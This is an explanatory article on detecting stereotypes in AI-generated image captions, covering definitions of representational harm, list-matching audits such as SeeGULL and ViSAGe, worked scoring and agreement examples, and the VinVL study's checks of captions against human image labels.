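# Detecting stereotypes in text and image captions generated by AI models

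## What a stereotype in a caption is, and how an audit looks for one

A caption contains a stereotype when the AI model that wrote it gives a person in the picture a trait, an object or a role because of the group the person seems to belong to. A caption is any text that a model writes to describe an image, from one sentence to several paragraphs. Captions describe pictures to blind and low-vision people and help search engines index images, and developers use them in bulk to train image generators. An audit is a systematic check of a model's captions for stereotypes.

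### From image to caption

A captioning model has two parts. A vision component turns the pixels into numerical features, and a language component writes the caption one word at a time, basing each word on those features and the words before it. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) describes this design in VinVL, a leading system of its day that wrote one sentence per picture. *Harnessing Caption Detailness for Data-Efficient Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) explains that newer models still have both parts, pairing a vision transformer with a large language model. Their captions are far longer and more detailed.

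Even a long caption leaves out most of a picture. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the caption of a kitchen photograph mentions only wooden cabinets and black appliances. Choosing what to mention is subjective, so a captioning system can treat groups of people unequally. Its vision component might treat a football as important only when the person beside it looks masculine. Its language component, having begun with "A woman", might continue with a gender stereotype from its training text. The whole system might mention a paintbrush only when the hand holding it has light skin. In the football and paintbrush examples, the captions can be biased even if every word in them is true.

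Captioning models differ considerably in what they describe. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave the same 10,000 images and the same three prompts to four models, mostly from 2024. They then trained a classifier (a model that learns from labelled examples to sort text) to identify which model wrote each caption. It was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In tests with three of the models, accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had paraphrased the captions, and reached 93% on keywords alone, so the captions differed in content as well as wording. Tao and colleagues did not compare social groups, but their result suggests that an audit's findings about one captioning model may not apply to another, even on the same photographs.

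### What counts as a stereotype

A stereotype is a generalised belief about the traits, behaviour or role of a social group, applied to its members. *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025) distinguishes it from prejudice, which is a feeling about a group, and from discrimination, which is an action against one. The paper's examples state the belief outright, such as "Older employees struggle with technology". A caption usually attaches an attribute, such as "poor" or "sombrero", to one person without stating the generalisation, so the auditor has to infer it.

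*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter definition: stereotyping text presents the members of a group as sharing a trait that distinguishes them from outsiders, and treats that trait as a mark of genuine membership. "Gay men are not very masculine" meets this definition because it implies that a masculine gay man is less typical of his group. The definition covers favourable and neutral traits as well as insulting ones.

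Favourable stereotypes are easy to miss. Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *True and Moral by Repetition*, give "Elderly people are wise" and "Mexicans are fun-loving" as examples, and review evidence that such beliefs hide variation within a group and penalise people who do not fit. In one of their experiments, sixty Americans rated stereotypes they had just seen as truer than new ones (4.14 against 3.93 on a six-point scale). In a second, people judged it less wrong to apply a repeated stereotype than an unrepeated one to a new member of the group (42.1 against 44.2 out of 100). Both effects were small, and the participants read bare statements rather than captions, but a captioning model can repeat an attribute across a very large number of pictures.

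Toxicity is a different property from stereotyping. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The caption "An elderly woman struggles with her phone" is polite, but it is a stereotype if the woman in the photograph is only holding the phone. An insult about one person's haircut is toxic and may involve no group. Perspective API's scoring service stays active only until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

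A factual description of appearance is not in itself a stereotype. If a woman is wearing a headscarf, a caption may say so. But captions that are each accurate can still show a stereotype when many are compared. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied image tagging, where a system attaches single words to a picture. They point to systems that tend to tag men with professions and women with features of their appearance. Even if every tag is correct, the pattern suggests that work matters for men and looks matter for women.

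An audit also has to separate stereotypes from plain errors. Captioning researchers use the term "hallucination" when models introduce incorrect or irrelevant details, as *Visual Attention Never Fades* (2025) describes it. Mentioning a bench that isn't in the image is not evidence of a stereotype. An error is evidence when it depends on the group of the person shown, such as when a system repeatedly labels female doctors "nurse". Fixing errors does not necessarily remove stereotypes. *Bias in the Picture* (2025) tested vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text, on 1,343 pairs of news images and questions, and found that greater faithfulness to the image did not guarantee less bias. A language model did the scoring, and people only partially checked it.

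### Five representational harms

Katzman and colleagues set out the ways in which tags can damage the standing of a group, and Wang and colleagues carried the scheme over to captions:

- Denying self-identification: the system imposes an identity, such as a gender, on people without their consent or even their knowledge.
- Reifying groups: the system treats the link between looks and group membership as natural and fixed, as when it reads gender from the length of someone's hair.
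- Stereotyping: the system reproduces an over-generalised belief that helps to keep a group in a lower social position.
- Erasing: the system fails to recognise people, attributes or objects that belong to a group, for instance by leaving a menorah untagged.
- Demeaning: the system casts a group as less worthy of respect, for instance by tagging a religious group's wedding clothes "costume".

Wang and colleagues list five representational harms, while Katzman and colleagues list four and treat the denial of self-identification as a harm to individuals that can lead to the others. The remedies for these harms also conflict, because a developer who removes every word for a social group avoids reifying groups but risks erasing them.

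Erasure is the hardest of the five to detect, because the evidence is missing from the text. Katzman and colleagues imagine a picture of suffragists marching, tagged "people", "walking" and "street". To call that erasure, an auditor needs some idea of what the tags should have included. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) requires the auditor to name who or what is missing, state what information the text should reflect, and describe a better alternative. The auditor should also identify the social or historical pattern that the omission repeats, since most omissions are harmless.

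### Three uses of the same methods

The most direct use is to audit captions of photographs. Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025), in *'We can see a savage'*, ran 100 archival pictures of "human zoos", exhibitions of colonised people, through the captioning function of the image generator Midjourney. They collected more than 3,800 captions, coded them by hand, and found cultural erasure in 54.5% and infantilisation, such as calling adults children, in 26.8%. They chose the pictures because the original exhibitions produced stereotypes, so these rates are weak evidence of how often captions of holiday photos contain them.

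In the second use, the caption is a tool for auditing an image generator. The auditor asks the generator for pictures, has another model describe them, and searches the descriptions for stereotypes. The ViSAGe study of how generators depict nationalities took this approach. *SoS* (2026) questioned a vision-language model about generated pictures and compared the answers with SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes about national groups. Pictures that FLUX made from Chinese prompts covered 61.9% of the visual stereotypes listed for Chinese people, while those made from Finnish prompts covered none of the ones listed for Finns. Part of that gap arises because SeeGULL lists few stereotypes for some groups. In any audit of this kind, an attribute in the description may also come from the describing model rather than the generator.

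The third use involves no image. Stories, profiles and answers about people can contain the same stereotypes. Most trained classifiers come from work on such text, and each uses its own set of labels. With no image to check an attribute against, the auditor has to rely on comparing groups and judging harm.

### The steps of an audit

An audit starts with a choice of photographs or prompts, which limits what the results can cover. The auditor then generates the text, preferably several times per input, because the same model can describe the same picture differently each time. Alenichev and colleagues kept generating captions, up to 80 per image, until no new kinds of harm appeared.

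The next part of an audit is the detector, which decides whether a text contains a stereotype. It may be a word list, a statistic, a classifier, a person, or a large language model instructed to decide (an LLM judge). Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should write down exactly what they want to measure before they build the detector, and that many don't. They criticise StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of language models, for giving crowdworkers only a loose definition of a stereotype, so workers could disagree about whether a factually true generalisation counts as one.

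After detection, the auditor compares groups to find disparities, which are differences in how often an attribute or score appears. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found crime-related words nearly three times as often in generated captions of people labelled male as in those of people labelled female. The last step is to judge whether the captions are harmful, which counting alone cannot determine. The study judged them safe overall because the words were rare in both groups and some were harmless, such as a word printed on a sign in the picture.

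### One caption and four questions

In an invented example, a photograph shows a man in a sombrero behind a crate of oranges, with a neutral expression. The model's caption is, "A poor but cheerful Mexican man in a sombrero sells fruit at a market." The auditor has 200 such photographs of market sellers, each with one caption. Annotators took the seller to be Mexican in 100 of them and Swedish in the other 100.

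| Attribute | Is a stereotyped attribute mentioned? | Does the image support it? | Is it said more often of one group? | Is saying it harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| poor | Yes | No, a photograph cannot show it | Yes: 12 captions against 3 | Probably, since it lowers the man's standing |
| sombrero | Yes | Yes | Yes: 9 against 0, but 10 photographs of the first group show a sombrero and none of the second do | Open to dispute |
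| cheerful | Yes, if the list includes "fun-loving" | No, his face is neutral | No: 15 against 14 | Weak case |

The three methods give different results. A word list would flag all three attributes. A check against the picture would flag "cheerful" and "poor" but not "sombrero". A comparison of groups would not flag "cheerful", which the model seems to use for market scenes in general, but it would flag "sombrero" unless the auditor also counted the hats in the pictures. Only "poor" fails every test, and someone still has to decide whether that link does harm. People from Mexico may decide differently from people elsewhere.

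The caption calls the man "Mexican", but nothing in the photograph establishes his nationality, so the caption imposes an identity on him. The annotators who sorted the photographs did the same. Wang and colleagues concede that their own gender and skin-tone labels also imposed identities, and may have mislabelled some people.

### Measuring the detector

Precision and recall measure how accurately a detector finds stereotypes. Suppose careful readers find stereotypes in 20 of 100 captions, and a detector flags 25 captions, including 15 of those 20. Precision is the share of flagged captions that contain stereotypes, which is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of captions containing stereotypes that the detector flagged, which is 15 out of 20, or 75%. A detector that uses list matching, which means searching for words on a prepared list, might wrongly flag "poor lighting" and miss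 "dressed in rags".

Precision falls when stereotypes are rare. The detector above raised false alarms on 10 of the 80 harmless captions. If it checked 1,000 captions that included the same 20 stereotypes, it would raise about 122 false alarms at that rate, and precision would drop to roughly 11%. Recall would stay at 75%.

Someone has to supply the correct answers, usually several people, and they will not always agree. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between two raters after correcting for chance:

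kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each mark 20 of 100 captions as stereotyped. Both mark the same 12, and neither marks 72 others, so they agree on 84% of captions. Two people marking 20% at random would agree 68% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa divides the agreement above chance (0.84 − 0.68 = 0.16) by the most that is possible (1 − 0.68 = 0.32), which gives 0.5, a weaker result than 84% suggests. A rater who marked nothing would still agree with one who marked 20 on 80% of captions, but kappa would be zero.

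Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, contrast it with reliability, which is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) gives a practical reason to distinguish them: an unreliable bias measure may rest on a sound idea that needs better execution, but an invalid one may be measuring something else.

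Suppose 8 of the 20 stereotyped captions are favourable, and an auditor uses a toxicity score as the detector. It flags 10 of the 12 unfavourable captions and none of the favourable ones, with identical results on every run. Its reliability is perfect, but its recall is 50%. Now suppose the raters had been told to mark only negative statements. The answer key would shrink to 12 captions, recall would rise to 83%, and kappa between the raters might be excellent, but the detector would still miss every favourable stereotype. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that needs several kinds of evidence. Here it would help to check whether the scores follow a neighbouring property, such as rudeness, more closely than they should.

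## Matching captions against lists of known stereotypes

List matching is the simplest way to detect stereotypes in captions. A computer can search millions of captions for the words on a list, and anyone can see which word triggered a match. But a match shows only that a caption mentions a stereotyped attribute, and the search cannot find an attribute that is missing from the list.

### Building SeeGULL

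Auditors need a list of known stereotypes because a frequent association is not always a stereotype. Text may link women with both breast cancer and nursing, but only the link with nursing is a common stereotype. Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) give this example in *SeeGULL*, which aimed to build a broader list than researchers had written by hand. Each entry pairs an identity with an attribute, such as (Italian, gangsters) or (Greeks, proud). They count 179 national or regional groups in SeeGULL, compared with 36 in StereoSet and 46 in CrowS-Pairs.

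The list began with 100 known stereotype pairs. Each prompt gave a language model (PaLM, GPT-3 or T0) two of these pairs, and the model continued the pattern with new ones. Two pairs can be chosen from 100 in 4,950 ways, and running each choice five times in both orders makes 49,500 prompts. Showing more than two examples produced fewer new pairs, because the models' output stayed closer to the examples. These prompts and smaller runs for American and Indian states produced 80,977 candidates.

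Some of the candidates were noise, so people had to check them. Jha and colleagues first ranked the pairs by a salience score, which is high when the models link an attribute to one country much more than to the rest of its region. They kept the top 1,000 pairs for each of eight world regions. For each pair, three annotators living in the region said whether they knew the stereotype as a commonly held opinion, even if they did not agree with it.

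The resulting list contains 7,750 pairs that at least one annotator recognised as a stereotype. All three annotators recognised only 1,171 of them, or about 15%. The answers also depended on where the annotators lived. A second group came from the same regions but lived in North America. All three in this group who judged (Indian, smell bad) recognised it, while none of the annotators living in South Asia did. Two annotators living in Iran's region recognised (Iranian, cruel), but none in North America did. SeeGULL includes the individual labels so that auditors can set their own threshold, along with offensiveness ratings for many of the attributes.

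SeeGULL has gaps because it is only in English and the 100 starting pairs influenced what the models generated. Jha and colleagues warn users not to treat it as a benchmark that can "prove lack of bias".

### ViSAGe: from the list to the pictures

*ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) used SeeGULL to audit the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. It relied mainly on people's judgments of the images, but also tested whether stereotypes could be detected more cheaply from captions.

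Many of SeeGULL's 1,994 distinct attributes, such as kindness and talkativeness, cannot be reliably shown in a picture. Others can be seen directly, like a sombrero, or suggested by clothes and surroundings, like poverty. Three annotators therefore rated how strongly they agreed that each attribute "can be visually depicted in an image". Jha and colleagues kept only the 385 attributes for which all three agreed or strongly agreed. A majority vote would have kept more than 800.

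The list has 63 visible stereotypes for Australians, 46 for Mexicans and 34 for Indians, but just one each for about 30 groups, including the Swiss and Canadians. A caption describing a Swiss person could therefore be full of clichés and still match at most one word on the list.

The generator made 2,025 pictures, 15 for each of 135 nationalities (five from each of three prompts, such as "a photo of a Mexican person"). Two older models produced the captions. CLIP, which represents images and text as points in the same numerical space, picked out stored phrases that lay close to each picture. BART, a language model, then turned those phrases into sentences. Jha and colleagues searched the top 50 captions for each picture, about 100,000 in all, for the attributes on the list.

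A search for every attribute in SeeGULL returned words such as "attractive" and "smart", which are hard to verify in a picture. Restricting the search to the 385 visible attributes gave more concrete results, such as "sombrero" for Mexicans, "poor" for Bangladeshis and "elegant" for the French.

### The salience score

A raw count would favour words that appear in everyone's captions. ViSAGe therefore ranks the matches with a modified form of tf-idf, a standard measure from search engines:

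salience(attribute, group) = tf(attribute, group) × idf(attribute)

The term frequency, tf, is how often the attribute appears in the group's captions. The inverse document frequency, idf, is larger when the attribute is rare across all captions.

In an invented example, an auditor has 100 captions for each of ten nationalities. A word's tf is the share of a group's captions that contain it, and its idf is ln(1,000/n), where n is the number of captions across all groups that contain it. ViSAGe also smooths its frequencies, but this example does not.

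| Attribute | Mexican captions (of 100) | Other captions (of 900) | tf | idf | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sombrero | 20 | 0 | 0.20 | ln(1,000/20) = 3.91 | 0.78 |
| colorful | 40 | 360 | 0.40 | ln(1,000/400) = 0.92 | 0.37 |
| festive | 4 | 0 | 0.04 | ln(1,000/4) = 5.52 | 0.22 |

The score ranks "sombrero" first even though "colorful" appears twice as often, as it is designed to do. But it also ranks "colorful" above "festive", even though "colorful" appears in exactly 40% of the captions of every group and "festive" appears only in captions of Mexicans. This happens because the score combines how common a word is with how exclusive it is to one group. The score is useful for deciding which matches to look at first, but a high score does not establish that a model treats groups differently.

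### What people saw in the same pictures

Jha and colleagues asked annotators living in the United States which attributes the pictures contained. Each picture came with a list that mixed visible stereotypes of the nationality in the prompt with an equal number of random visible attributes. The annotators ticked the attributes they could see and drew a box around the evidence. They did not know the nationality, so it could not influence their answers. Three people judged each of the 40,057 combinations of picture and attribute.

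The study then calculates a likelihood for each attribute by dividing the number of times annotators ticked it by the number of times they saw it beside a group's pictures. With 15 pictures and three annotators, an attribute would be seen 45 times, so nine ticks would give a likelihood of 0.2. "Poor" reached 0.5 for Bangladeshis. Jha and colleagues took this to mean that "poor" applied to about half of the pictures, but the same value could arise if every picture got a tick from one or two of the three annotators.

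ViSAGe defines a group's stereotypical tendency as the average likelihood of its stereotypes divided by that of its random attributes. For Mexicans, the likelihoods were 0.20 and 0.09, a ratio of 2.17. Across all groups, stereotypes were about three times as likely to appear as random attributes. This figure is consistent with pooling the groups before dividing. The finite ratios in the published tables average about seven because a few are very large.

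Individual ratios can be misleading. For 20 groups, the annotators never or almost never ticked a random attribute, so the ratio is infinite or undefined. These groups include the Togolese, whose stereotypes had a likelihood of 0.35, and Thais, whose stereotypes had one of only 0.01. The tables also list Nepal twice, probably because SeeGULL includes both "Nepali" and "Nepalese", and the two ratios are 5.94 and 0.62. With only 15 pictures per group and few attributes, a different wording or random draw can change the result a great deal.

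For 18 groups, however, including the French, Spanish and Chileans, annotators ticked random attributes more often than stereotypes. This could mean that the generator avoids those stereotypes, or that SeeGULL lists the wrong ones.

### How often the captions agreed with people

ViSAGe compares the two methods with a single figure. Of the visible stereotypes that the caption search found for a group, 44.69% also had a high likelihood according to the annotators. The study does not define "high".

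ViSAGe's figure of 44.69% resembles precision rather than recall, because it covers only the stereotypes that the caption search found. Suppose annotators see 40 stereotypes across a set of groups, and the caption search finds 20, of which 9 are among those 40. Precision is 9 out of 20, or 45%, and recall is 9 out of 40, or 22.5%. If the annotators had seen only 10 stereotypes, including the same 9, recall would be 90% and precision would still be 45%, so ViSAGe's figure is compatible with either level of recall.

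The method also compares captions and annotations by group, not picture by picture. "Sombrero" counts as confirmed if it appears in captions of Mexicans and annotators often tick it for Mexicans, even if the captions and ticks concern different pictures. Checking each caption against its own picture could give a lower figure.

The unconfirmed matches included "cow" and "elephant" for Indians, although the pictures did not necessarily contain either animal. Both words are on SeeGULL's list for Indians, so the search worked correctly and the captions were probably wrong. Jha and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but one likely explanation is the way the captions were produced. CLIP selects phrases whose numerical representations are close to the picture's, and phrases about cows and elephants may be close to pictures of Indian people because the two often appeared together in its training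 data. BART would then write the animals into the caption.

If so, the stereotype came from the captioning model, but the audit attributed it to the image generator. The salience score makes this worse because a captioning error that affects only one group looks distinctive. In the invented example, "cow" would score 0.22, the same as "festive" for Mexicans, if it wrongly appeared in four captions of Indians and nowhere else.

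### How word matching fails

A word search can misclassify even an accurate caption. The list entries below are real SeeGULL attributes, but the captions are invented.

| Problem | List entry | Caption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | sombrero | "Two men in sombreros" | Missed, if the search needs the exact word |
| Spelling | colorful | "A woman in a colourful shawl" | Missed |
| Part of a longer word | car | "A girl wearing a scarf" | False match, if the search accepts parts of words |
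| Synonym | underweight | "An emaciated man on a bench" | Missed |
| Negation | dirty | "His shirt is worn but not dirty" | False match |
| Several senses | watch | "A man checks his watch" | False match, if the stereotype concerned watching |
| Wrong target | dark | "A man in front of a dark wall" | False match |

Some of these problems are easy to fix. A lemmatiser, which reduces words to their dictionary forms, turns "sombreros" into "sombrero". But it also turns "tired" into "tire", which is probably why the version of SeeGULL's list in *SoS* lists "tire" as a stereotype of Chinese and Japanese people. A caption about a car could match that entry.

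Adding synonyms from a dictionary such as WordNet raises recall, but each new word brings more false matches. Negation and words applied to the wrong target are harder problems, because handling them requires working out what each word refers to. Negation is probably the smaller problem, since captions rarely need to mention what is absent.

Words for colour and light are especially ambiguous. ViSAGe's most salient attributes included "dark" for both Mexicans and Sudanese people, and "brown" for Mexicans. Jha and colleagues note that words such as "brown" and "black" may describe a person's appearance or simply a colour in the picture. An auditor has to read the captions to tell which is meant.

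### Crime words in 200 million captions

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, discussed in the previous section, uses list matching on a much larger scale. It audits a dataset of about 400 million web images and their accompanying text, which developers have used to train image generators. The researchers drew a red frame around each of the almost 200 million people their software detected and had the vision-language model InternVL3-8B describe the person inside it. They instructed the model to be objective and to avoid "subjective or emotional descriptions".

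They then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words, from "thief" and "terrorist" to "money-laundering" and "parole". The list extends one from earlier research but omits words such as "insane" that do not clearly indicate crime. Depending on the group, between 0.1% and 0.3% of captions contained at least one of these words. The rate for people labelled Middle Eastern was twice the rate for people labelled White. In a collection of this size, these rates amount to about 200,000 to 600,000 captions.

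*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* notes harmless matches from words printed in the picture and from words with more than one meaning. The list includes "battery", which can mean a crime or a phone part, and "conviction", which can mean a guilty verdict or a firm belief. The audit doesn't report how many matches are harmless, so the list's precision is unknown.

Harmless matches can also hide part of a disparity. Suppose 0.3% of men's captions and 0.1% of women's contain a crime word, a ratio of three. If harmless matches account for 0.05 percentage points in each group, removing them leaves 0.25% and 0.05%, a ratio of five. If nearly all the harmless matches came from men's captions, perhaps because men more often wore shirts with aggressive slogans, the true ratio would be lower than three. An auditor could settle this by reading a few hundred matches from each group.

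The same 63 words showed a larger disparity in the text that originally accompanied the images on the web. Among images whose text contained crime words, those of people labelled Middle Eastern were over-represented by 206%, and those of people labelled White were under-represented by 22%. These figures imply a rate about four times as high for the Middle Eastern group as for the White group, compared with twice as high in the generated captions. The comparison is rough because the two counts use different units, but it suggests that the captioning model reproduced only part of the association in the web text.

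The remaining gap may come from the images rather than the captioning model. The researchers point out that images of Middle Eastern people in the collection often contain signs of armed conflict, which an accurate caption may mention. A word list cannot distinguish such a caption from one that calls an ordinary man a "terrorist".

### Audits of newer image generators

Auditors still use captions to study image generators, but the captions now come from better models. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, lists caption analysis among the main kinds of automated audit, along with software that labels people's attributes and comparisons of numerical representations.

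*SoS*, a recent example, studied whether seven image generators produce stereotyped pictures when the prompt is in a particular language. It prompted Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, to "describe this image in detail". It then identified the words that were unusually common in the descriptions for each language, and only afterwards compared them with SeeGULL's list of stereotypes.

The descriptions seem more reliable than ViSAGe's captions. An annotator checked 300 images and confirmed 96.4% of the words supplied by the descriptions. This figure is not directly comparable with ViSAGe's 44.69%, because it concerns words in individual images and the researchers had first removed words for things that are hard to see. Still, it suggests that inventions like the cows and elephants are less common with a newer model.

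The stereotype lists have flaws that better captions do not fix. FLUX's 61.9% coverage of the Chinese stereotypes is 13 of 21 words. Those 21 include "left", "clear" and "bright", which could describe almost any picture, and "china" and "chinese", so a caption that only names the country could count as a stereotype. The Finnish list has a single word, "sauna", so its coverage can only be 0% or 100%.

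The open search found associations that SeeGULL would have missed. Trees appeared in more than 68% of the pictures that one version of Stable Diffusion made from Finnish prompts. The word "blood", which is not on the Chinese list, appeared in descriptions of 24.7% of the pictures that Kandinsky 2.1 made from Chinese prompts. Not every such word is a stereotype, so someone has to judge each one. But *SoS* concludes that relying on fixed lists "can be limiting", and its results support that.

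Other audits use a list of stereotypes but ask a model about the picture directly instead of matching captions, which avoids the problems of synonyms and spelling. In an early example, *Language Agents for Detecting Implicit Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Models at Scale* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2023) extracted 4,123 pairs such as ("terrorist", "Middle Eastern") from collections of toxic posts, gave the trait to an image generator, and had a vision-language model classify the group of the person in the picture. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) had GPT-4o answer a set list of yes-or-no questions about stereotyped clothing, objects and other attributes, and scored each picture by the share of yes answers.

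*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough of these audits. It took stereotypes from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs and used three prompts for each: one neutral, one requesting the stereotype and one requesting its opposite. In one set, the first prompt is for a picture of a person sprinting on a track, and the other two specify a Black person and a White person. A vision-language model then classified each picture as showing the stereotyped attribute, the opposite attribute or neither.

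With neutral prompts, the generator Qwen-Image produced the stereotype in 52.5% of pictures and the opposite in 5.4%. A second judging model, GPT-5.4, labelled fewer pictures either way, at 37.0% and 3.5%. Because Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 stereotypes and kept only the 1,831 where Qwen-Image's pictures had already leaned towards the stereotype, these figures don't estimate how often the generator stereotypes people in general. The lean was real, though, since new pictures showed it for 61.2% of a sample of the retained stereotypes, compared with 8.7% of a sample of the rejected ones.

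The explicit prompts also provide a test that ViSAGe lacked. If a generator can draw an attribute and the judge can recognise it, the judge should find it when the prompt specifies it. The generator and judge usually failed this test for stereotypes about socioeconomic status, disability, sexual orientation and nationality. The requests for the stereotype and for its opposite both succeeded in at most 12% of cases, and the judge answered "neither" for more than 70% of the neutral pictures. Dai and colleagues conclude that, for these subjects, a low rate of stereotypes does not show that a generator avoids them.

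The result for socioeconomic status contrasts with ViSAGe, where all three annotators accepted "poor" as a visible attribute and people often ticked it for images of Bangladeshis. The studies used different generators and different questions, so their results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that people may infer poverty from cues that are not enough for a model to infer it. An auditor who finds no match for "poor" should therefore test whether the captioning model uses the word for pictures that people agree show poverty.

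## Checking captions against what the picture shows

A word list can find "poor" in a caption, but it cannot establish whether the person in the picture looks poor. To check that, an auditor needs another description of the same picture to compare with the caption. In their VinVL study, Wang and colleagues worked out how to make this comparison for thousands of captions at a time. They aimed to develop ways of measuring harm, with VinVL as the test case, and they are unusually open about where each measurement goes wrong.

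### Four descriptions of each picture

The study used two collections of captioned images. COCO (Common Objects in Context) contains photographs from Flickr, and paid online workers wrote five captions for each. Conceptual Captions contains pictures from the web with one caption each, adapted from the alt text that websites attach to images. VinVL captioned 17,360 pictures from COCO and 14,560 from Conceptual Captions.

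Each COCO picture then had four descriptions:

- Human labels: the objects, attributes and relationships that annotators saw in the picture, with the perceived gender and skin tone of the largest person. The labels for people come from *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), which collected them for 28,315 people in COCO.
- System labels: what VinVL's vision component detected.
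- Human captions: the five sentences from the online workers.
- System captions: the one sentence from VinVL.

Comparing these descriptions can help trace an error to its source. Suppose VinVL's caption mentions a handbag that is missing from the human labels. If the system labels include a handbag, the vision component probably introduced it. If they don't, the language component probably added it, perhaps because the human captions in its training data often mention handbags with women.

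Before comparing captions with labels, the researchers had to put both in the same form. Software split each caption into objects, their attributes, and the relationships between them. "A tired woman holds a cup" would become "woman", "cup", "woman: tired" and "woman holds cup". The software then replaced each word with its most common meaning in the dictionary WordNet, so that different words for the same thing would match. This step causes some errors. For example, "controller" usually refers to a video game device in these captions, but its most common meaning in WordNet is a kind of accountant.

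### Three kinds of unsupported word

Wang and colleagues reasoned that when a caption contains information that the picture does not provide, the information may come from a stereotype. They looked for three kinds of unsupported word:

- Not visible in principle: no picture can establish the attribute. The study used lists of words for mood, ethnicity, occupation, attractiveness and similar qualities.
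- Too specific: the caption says "apple" where the human labels say only "fruit".
- Hallucinated: the caption mentions something that a picture could show but this one does not, such as a handbag when nobody has one.

In the opening section's invented caption about the market seller, "Mexican" and "cheerful" would probably count as not visible in principle. "Sombrero" would pass if the human labels included "sombrero", but it would be too specific if they included only "hat".

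### Finding the errors that may be stereotypes

Wrongly mentioning an apple is unlikely to reflect a stereotype, so the study used a formula to pick out errors worth reading. It measures how strongly a word goes with a social group:

association(word) = the largest value, across groups, of P(group and word) − P(group) × P(word)

P stands for a proportion, such as the share of pictures that show a woman. Multiplying the two separate proportions gives the overlap expected if the word and the group were unrelated, and the formula measures the overlap beyond that. The study kept words that scored above 0.005, then ranked them by how often VinVL wrongly added them, because a repeated error is more likely than a single one to come from a stereotype.

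In an invented example, 1,000 photographs each show one person, of whom 400 are women and 600 are men.

| Word | Photographs of women | Photographs of men | Association | Above 0.005? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| handbag | 45 | 5 | 0.045 − 0.4 × 0.050 = 0.025 | Yes |
| apple | 20 | 30 | 0.020 − 0.4 × 0.050 = 0 | No |
| rifle | 0 | 4 | 0.004 − 0.6 × 0.004 = 0.0016 | No |

The formula correctly keeps "handbag" and drops "apple", but it also drops "rifle", even though every rifle appears with a man. A word's score is always lower than the share of pictures in which it appears, so a word found in fewer than 0.5% of pictures can never pass. In a set of 17,360 pictures, that excludes any word that appears in fewer than 87. This is a serious gap because the study's example of a likely racial stereotype is a gun wrongly mentioned in a caption of a Black person, and guns may well be that rare in COCO.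 The researchers did search separately for wrongly mentioned weapons.

The formula also assumes that words associated with a group are more likely to be stereotypes. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked 80 people in the United States which of COCO's 80 types of object are stereotypically associated with women or men, with each person judging only some of the objects. More than half of those asked about an object saw a stereotype in just 13 cases, including handbags (21 of 23 people linked them with women) and ties (11 of 14 with men). Nobody saw one in 18 others, including keyboards, which earlier research had treated as an example of gender bias. The formula can therefore shorten the list of errors, but someone still has to read those that remain.

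### Why 65% is an upper bound

VinVL's captions contained at least one unsupported word for 11,328 of the COCO pictures (65%) and 11,539 of the Conceptual Captions pictures (79%). In COCO, 68% of the cases were hallucinations, 23% were words for things a picture cannot show, and 9% were words that were too specific. Wang and colleagues describe both totals as "overinclusive" upper bounds. They give examples of captions that probably reflect stereotypes but do not count how many such captions there are, so the number of stereotyped captions could be far lower than these totals.

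Many of the flagged words were probably correct. Annotators do not label everything in a picture, so an object they missed looks like a hallucination when it appears in VinVL's caption. In WordNet, "street" is a kind of "road", so a caption containing "street" can count as too specific when the annotators wrote "road". The lists of invisible attributes include mood, so the method would flag "happy" even if the person in the picture was smiling broadly.

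The 79% for Conceptual Captions is even less reliable. That collection has no human labels, so the researchers compared VinVL's caption with the single human caption for each picture. Some human captions hardly describe the picture, such as "make a recipe that will please the whole family with this recipe!" An accurate caption of the food would then be counted as having several unsupported words. The comparison also misses any hallucination that appears in both captions.

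Even as upper bounds, the totals cover only unsupported words, so they miss stereotypes that arise from true details or omissions.

Newer audits can have a model check the caption against the picture, which avoids the gaps in human labels. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* used a model to choose the better of two captions, with instructions to treat "unverifiable inferences as hallucinations" unless visible text or symbols clearly supported them. This rule covers both absent objects and attributes that no picture can establish. It would also apply to unsupported inferences about disability, such as a description in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) that suggested a woman had impaired vision. But the result depends on how accurately the judging model interprets the picture, and that model may share the captioning model's stereotypes.

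### Objects that captions mention for some people only

Captions can also treat groups differently in which of the objects in a picture they mention. To test for this, Wang and colleagues took the 500 most common types of object in COCO. For each type, they selected the pictures that contained both the object and a person labelled with a gender, and recorded whether VinVL's caption mentioned the object. They repeated the test with labels for skin tone.

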